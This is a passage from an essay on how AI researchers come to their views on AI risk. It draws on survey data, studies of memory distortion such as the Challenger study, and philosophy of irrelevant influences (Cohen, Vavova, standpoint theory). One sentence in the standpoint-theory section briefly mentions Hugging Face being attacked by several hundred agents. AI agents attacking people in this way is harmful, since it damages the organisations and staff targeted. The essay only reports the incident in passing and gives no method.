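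**Thinking about the subject.** In AI Impacts' survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about them. As with Field's correlation, worry could be the cause or the result. (A table in the journal version shows a far larger difference, with 71 percent of the first group putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent. Another table puts the same group's median for that outcome at 5 percent, so one of them must be wrong.)

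The explanations also overlap. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will probably expect AGI later and see less reason to take a job in safety. Since the surveys mostly compare two answers at a time, they can't show how much any factor would matter if the others stayed the same. I think that expectations about what AI will become matter more than employer or gender for worries about losing control, and that the role of values is largely untested.

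Ordinary researchers may not see safety and bias as rival priorities. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,329 of its survey respondents how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and for a random subset it included work on bias in the list of examples. Both groups gave practically the same answers. Researchers who saw either kind of work as a distraction from the other should have answered differently depending on whether bias was listed.

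### The missing question

None of these surveys appears to have asked researchers whether a particular event led to their concern. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the subject, where they had studied and how long they had worked in their field. O'Donovan and colleagues asked what worried people most, but apparently not when the worry began. Field's survey tested a reading passage rather than asking about earlier influences.

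Because the surveys don't ask about formative incidents, their results can't show how researchers who had one differ from colleagues who didn't. A woman who puts bias first may have watched a face tracker fail on her, read *Gender Shades* in a seminar, or joined a laboratory that works on fairness, and she gives the same answer in each case. A man who began to worry about extinction in 2023 also gives the same answer whatever prompted his worry.

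The monthly panel could do better with little extra effort, because it already has its members' forecasts from before July 2026. It could ask them now whether any event in the past year changed which risk they put first, and check their answers against those forecasts. Some members would probably report a change that their forecasts don't show. Others may have changed their forecasts a lot without noticing, particularly if they moved a few points a month.

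## What can a researcher's origin story prove?

The surveys never ask researchers what started their concern, so most evidence about formative incidents comes from the researchers' own stories. A listener might reasonably wonder whether the incident happened as told and whether the resulting belief deserves any trust. These questions are fairly separate, because how accurately a researcher remembers an incident doesn't determine whether the belief is well supported.

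### How well do people remember a turning point?

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on January 28, 1986. About 23 hours later, 106 students in a psychology class at Emory University wrote down how they had heard the news. In the fall of 1988, the psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked 44 of them who were still at the university how they had heard it.

*Phantom flashbulbs* (Neisser and Harsch, 1992) begins with two accounts by a student, RT, of how she heard about the Challenger disaster. The day after it happened, she wrote that some people had walked into her religion class talking about it, and that she watched the coverage in her room after class. In 1988, she recalled that she had been watching television with her roommate when a news flash came on. She gave her 1988 account the top confidence rating on every point, including where she was and who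 was with her.

Many of the others did no better. Harsch (2010) explains in *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* that the later accounts could earn two points each for the place, the activity and the source of the news, and one more for minor details. The average score was 2.95 out of 7. Three students got full marks, and 15 got 0 or 1. The students' average confidence was 4.17 out of 5, and the confident students were not significantly more accurate than the hesitant ones. Only 11 of the 44 remembered filling out the first questionnaire.

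Six months later Harsch interviewed 40 of the students and showed them their handwritten answers from 1986, but this did not bring back any lost memories. Most of the students whose memories had changed seemed to prefer the new version, and one suggested that he must have filled out the original in a rush.

By then the students had settled on their stories. Those who told the most consistent story in 1988 and 1989 were also the most confident in it, whether or not it matched what they wrote in 1986. A researcher who has told the same story for ten years may also have settled on an inaccurate one. Craik and Jacoby's *What Are Flashbulb Memories?* describes a ten-year study of memories of September 11 in which people tended to repeat their mistakes about how they had heard the news. They often corrected their mistakes about the attacks themselves, possibly because they saw news reports, which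 could not correct their memories of how they had heard.

Feelings matter a lot in origin stories, and people seem to overrate their memory for those too. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Not so total recall* describes another study in which people were questioned one week, 11 months and 35 months after September 11 and remained convinced that they remembered their emotions accurately.

These studies don't apply perfectly to AI researchers. The students recalled how they heard about something that happened to other people, and most had little reason to think about that moment again. Someone who changed careers has more reason to remember why, and may have emails or code from the time.

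Mistaking a later event for the first one could matter a lot, though. On the day after the disaster, 21 percent of the students said they had learned of it from television, and two and a half years later 45 percent said so. Neisser and Harsch suggest that many of them really had watched the coverage but misremembered it as how they first heard the news. Similarly, a colleague's argument might start a researcher worrying, but she might later remember a startling demonstration from a month afterward as the beginning. Her story would then credit the demonstration instead of the argument.

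A memory with one wrong detail may still be accurate in other respects. Neisser vividly remembered a radio announcer interrupting a baseball game with news of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but later realized that nobody broadcasts baseball in December. Other psychologists then pointed out that the radio had carried a football game that afternoon between two New York teams with the same names as baseball teams, so he may have got only the sport wrong.

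Stories also don't always become more dramatic with time. Harsch went back to the Challenger accounts twenty years later, expecting the 1989 versions to be better stories than the earlier ones, but they contained fewer emotional comments, and two raters found them less interesting. The 1989 versions were spoken and the earlier ones written, which may have affected the ratings. But the students weren't giving talks about the Challenger, whereas a researcher who tells an origin story to audiences can see which parts they like.

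### Remembering an earlier self

Most origin stories also describe what the researcher used to think, which nobody else could see at the time. In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross published an experiment with students who wanted better study skills. The students rated their own skills, then a random half took a course while the rest stayed on a waiting list. When Conway and Ross later asked everyone to recall those first ratings, the students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had. The waiting-list students showed no such bias. The course didn't raise grades, but the students who took it could believe they had improved because they remembered a worse starting point.

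Ross went on to argue that people fill gaps in memory with a theory about themselves. Someone who expects to have changed remembers a bigger change than there was. According to Harsch, Ross thought people more often expect to have stayed the same, and so assume their past opinions were like their present ones.

Origin stories could therefore overstate or understate how much a researcher's views changed. Suppose a researcher put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent in 2021 and puts it at 10 percent now. She may remember having dismissed the danger completely if she thinks of herself as a convert, or having said 10 percent all along if she thinks she was always worried. What she wrote in 2021 would show what she believed then, as Hofstadter's 2022 article about GPT-3 does for him.

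Bengio describes a slow conversion. He writes that his concern "gradually grew during the winter and spring 2023", and that his immediate reaction to ChatGPT was to look for its failures. TIME opens its profile of him with a "visceral" reaction to the chatbot. TIME reports in the next sentence that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, but a reader is more likely to remember the first. Both accounts date from within a year of ChatGPT's release, so years of forgetting can't explain the difference in emphasis.

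Some of the errors in Bengio's story came from journalists. On May 31, 2023, the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told the BBC or anyone else. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around doing something useful. TIME first reported that it was in May that he had spoken out about the risks, then corrected the month to March. The correction matters because Hinton left Google at the beginning of May, so the wrong date would make Bengio seem to have followed Hinton when he had spoken out first.

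Hinton's story has two turning points, PaLM's explanation of a joke and his realization that digital networks can share what they learn. They are compatible, because the first changed his view of what the machines could already do and the second of how far they could go. But it is hard to use the story as evidence for either cause, and Hinton himself may not know whether he would have left Google if PaLM had failed to explain the joke.

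### Causes and grounds

Even an accurate origin story doesn't settle whether a researcher's belief is true. Treating it as if it did is the genetic fallacy. A critic commits it by dismissing a concern with "you only worry about extinction because you read Bostrom at nineteen", or "you only worry about bias because a face tracker failed on you". The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed by a fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, and would still accept it if he had made up the dream, as some historians suspect.

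People also commit the fallacy in reverse, when a moving story about how a concern began persuades them that the concern is correct. Audiences probably make this mistake more often, because it feels like sympathy.

Philosophers distinguish the grounds of a belief from its mere causes. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a reason to think it true. Being nineteen when a book came out can cause a belief about AI, but it isn't a reason to think that belief true.

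The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried that one of his own beliefs had such a cause. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic statements, whose truth also depends on the world. Harvard students mostly rejected it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was not a reason to think it was sound.

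One response is that Cohen needn't care. If his arguments were good, he still had them, and he could count himself lucky to have studied where people appreciated them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took roughly this view. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, answers that on this view people could ignore the most damning evidence about how they came to believe something. If you learned that somebody had hypnotized you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, although the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. (The capital is Augusta.)

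White thinks Cohen was really bothered by disagreement, since equally clever people at Harvard thought he was wrong. Vavova replies that a distorting influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees, as when a dictator has brainwashed the whole population. Likewise, if some pressure affects nearly all AI researchers, their agreement is not reassuring.

### Vavova's test

If being partly due to accident were enough to discredit a belief, we would have to give up almost all our beliefs. Vavova therefore looks for a way to tell harmful influences from harmless ones, and starts with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters later write to say that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to find the data convincing, and that they can't tell you which half you were in.

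It would be silly to reply that pet therapy does work, that you believe it does, and that you were therefore lucky enough not to be primed. You would be using the belief in question to vouch for itself. Suppose that the data justify 90 percent confidence if you read them properly, and that a primed reading is worthless, which would leave you at 50 percent. With an even chance of each, you should be about 70 percent confident. (These percentages are an illustration and not Vavova's.)

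Her rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is "independent" if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments that led to it. "Mistaken" covers being biased or overconfident as well as wrong. She rejects a stricter rule, under which people would have to give up any belief unless they could independently show they were reliable. No one can prove to a determined skeptic that they are not a brain in a vat, so the stricter rule would leave people with hardly any beliefs.

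Cohen probably fails the test. He considered the two schools equally good at training philosophers, for reasons unrelated to the analytic–synthetic distinction. Yet their students reached opposite views of the distinction, so something other than good reasoning must have influenced at least one group, and he had no independent reason to rule out his own. He would pass if he had known, for example, that Harvard's W. V. Quine, the distinction's most famous critic, was a captivating teacher and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a dull one. He could then have suspected that a professor's influence had swayed the Harvard students more than it had swayed him.

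Some philosophers hold that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable opinion. On that view, Ana and Tom, the imaginary researchers who interpreted a fluent chatbot differently, might both be entitled to their conclusions. Vavova points out that this wouldn't excuse someone who violates their own standards. If Ana raises her estimate after every impressive release but never lowers it after a disappointing year, she is making a mistake by her own standards.

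### Two cases

In the white mask incident, Buolamwini was a dark-skinned student who happened to be building a mirror that needed to find faces. Neither fact is a reason to think badly of anyone's software, but because of them she saw software fail, and that failure was evidence. The hidden images in Vavova's experiment, by contrast, gave people no new evidence and only distorted how they interpreted the evidence they already had.

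Someone could still have suspected that Buolamwini was mistaken, since one failure might come from poor lighting or a bug. "Gender Shades" removed much of that doubt by testing commercial systems on the faces of 1,270 other people. The error rates would be the same even if she had misremembered everything about the mask, so her belief that face software was much less accurate for some groups does not depend on her story. However, no error rate can establish that bias deserves attention before other risks.

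Suppose two classmates with the same grades need jobs, and each takes the first offer, one from a laboratory that studies loss of control and the other from a laboratory that studies fairness. Five years later, each is sure that their own laboratory works on the greatest danger, though neither thinks the other's laboratory is worse at training people.

This is like Cohen's situation, except that the researchers are also paid. If the first laboratory would have convinced nine out of ten recruits whether or not loss of control was the greatest danger, her being convinced has a likelihood ratio of one, so it isn't evidence either way. Repeating the arguments she learned there won't help, because her classmate has arguments too. By Vavova's test, she should be less sure unless she has an independent reason to trust her own laboratory's judgment more.

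Few real researchers are so easy to judge. Most chose their field partly because they already cared about it, so the agreement between their beliefs and their jobs is much weaker evidence that the job distorted their judgment. Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* and argues that an accidental influence can be a reason to re-examine a belief even if it doesn't defeat the belief. A researcher who can't tell how her job has affected her judgment could show her reasoning to people who don't depend on either laboratory and see how much of it they accept.

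The test is also less useful for priorities than for forecasts. Vavova's argument about Cohen depends on there being a fact about the distinction, so that one group of students must be wrong. But two people can rank risks differently without either being wrong about any fact. Bengio recounts that in 1939 Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction unlikely and considered it conservative to play down the possibility, while the physicist Leo Szilard considered it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. They disagreed about what caution required, and learning where each man went to school wouldn't show that either had made an error.

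### Can an experience reveal what others miss?

Critics usually mention researchers' backgrounds to discount their beliefs, but standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed from the 1970s on, treats some backgrounds as an advantage. Sandra Harding, one of its best-known defenders, argued that people whom institutions exclude or serve badly are often better placed to notice how those institutions work, because people who are served well have little reason to examine them. She advised researchers to start with questions that arise in the lives of people who are excluded or badly served, and to examine their own social position as critically as anything else they study. She called this "strong objectivity" and thought that ignoring the researcher's position made research less objective.

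The mask is a good example, because Buolamwini's mirror worked for a lighter-skinned volunteer, who could have used it all year without noticing a problem. In most versions of the theory, though, people reach a standpoint only by working out, usually with others, what their experiences have in common. Buolamwini had a similar experience in college, when a robot failed to detect her face, but she used her roommate's face instead and finished the assignment.

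The main objection to the theory is that it seems to undermine itself. If everyone sees the world from a limited position, so do those at the bottom, and the theory needs some neutral way to show that their view is better. The philosopher Louise Antony called a closely related difficulty the bias paradox. The objection matters in practice because people with similar experiences draw different lessons. El Kaliouby's company found that its software missed the smiles of Chinese customers, yet she remained optimistic about AI.

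A modest version of the theory survives this objection fairly well. People can learn from an experience where to look, then use a test that anyone can repeat to find out whether they were right. Harding wanted a stronger version, because the choice of questions also affects what science finds. She had a point, since a test of average accuracy would have given all three systems in "Gender Shades" respectable scores. But the modest version is enough to explain why a field should want researchers who have seen different things go wrong in their own lives.

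The theory is less helpful for loss of control, because nobody has lived under machines more capable than people and so no group can know from experience what that would be like. Hugging Face's staff have some relevant experience from being attacked by several hundred agents, but Delangue's conclusions from the attack were mostly about open models.

### The skeptics' own history

Skeptics have formative incidents too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong, and funders lost patience with promises like his during two long slumps, known as "AI winters", in the 1970s and from the late 1980s. A researcher who lost a grant in one of them may well have been suspicious of bold forecasts ever since.

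It would be as unfair to say "you only doubt it because of the AI winter" as to say the same kind of thing to Buolamwini. The failed promises were evidence. An old rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an idea of how strong it was. If something has failed to happen n times out of n, the chance that it happens next time is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

After five failed promises of human-level AI, Laplace's rule of succession gives the sixth a one in seven chance, about 14 percent. A skeptic can therefore cite the record as a reason to give the next promise much less weight, but not to ignore it. The rule also assumes that every promise is equally well founded, and people disagree about whether today's systems make this one different.

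There is some independent reason to think that such skeptics are mistaken. Malmendier and Nagel found that people who have lived through bad markets stay pessimistic about later ones, and something similar could happen to people who have lived through bad decades in AI. Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 also came much sooner than researchers had forecast. That should weaken the doubts of anyone who was skeptical about AI in mathematics, but it is hardly evidence against Marcus, who had predicted that AI would do unusually well there. People who worry about AI face the same kind of evidence when the dates they predicted pass, as Good's did.

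The slumps in neural network research can't explain why the three Turing Award winners disagree about AI risk. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and they turned out to be right. If that taught them to trust their own judgment over the majority's, the lesson would strengthen both LeCun's doubts about the danger and the others' alarm.

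### Wanting one's work to be good

Bengio suggests an influence on nearly everyone in the field. Most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, he writes, and it is painful to think they may have contributed to something destructive, so human nature leads them to brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. Psychologists call the tendency to favor conclusions that flatter us self-serving bias. Bengio thinks it affected him, and says he used to look the other way on misuse and catastrophe.

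His evidence is mostly introspection, and Conway and Ross's experiment gives us reason to be careful with it, since a convert is the kind of person who would exaggerate how blind he used to be. Surveys don't settle the matter either. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median chance of extinction, but almost all of them did AI research for a living, so comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal a bias they shared.

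A better comparison is with people who have no career in AI. If AI experts were playing down the danger to protect their self-image, we would expect outsiders to be more worried. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters were considerably less worried about extinction than the AI experts. The comparison is imperfect, because some of those experts had chosen to study the risk and superforecasters have forecasting habits of their own. Still, the result counts against the idea that self-serving bias is the main reason for skepticism.

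Warning people about a catastrophe can also flatter the person giving the warning, and Bengio asks both sides, himself included, to look for the emotions behind their certainty. His own change of mind is hard to explain as self-serving, because it meant doubting the value of decades of his work. But he now runs an organization whose purpose depends on the danger being real, so the wish to see his work as valuable may make it harder for him to change his mind back.

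He also says that certainty of doom and ridiculing other people's views as science fiction are both incompatible with an open mind, since nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too. But time machines were also science fiction, and nobody has built one, so calling an idea science fiction doesn't prove whether it will happen. LeCun still applies the label to an AI takeover, but he also has separate arguments about gradual progress that someone would have to answer on their merits.
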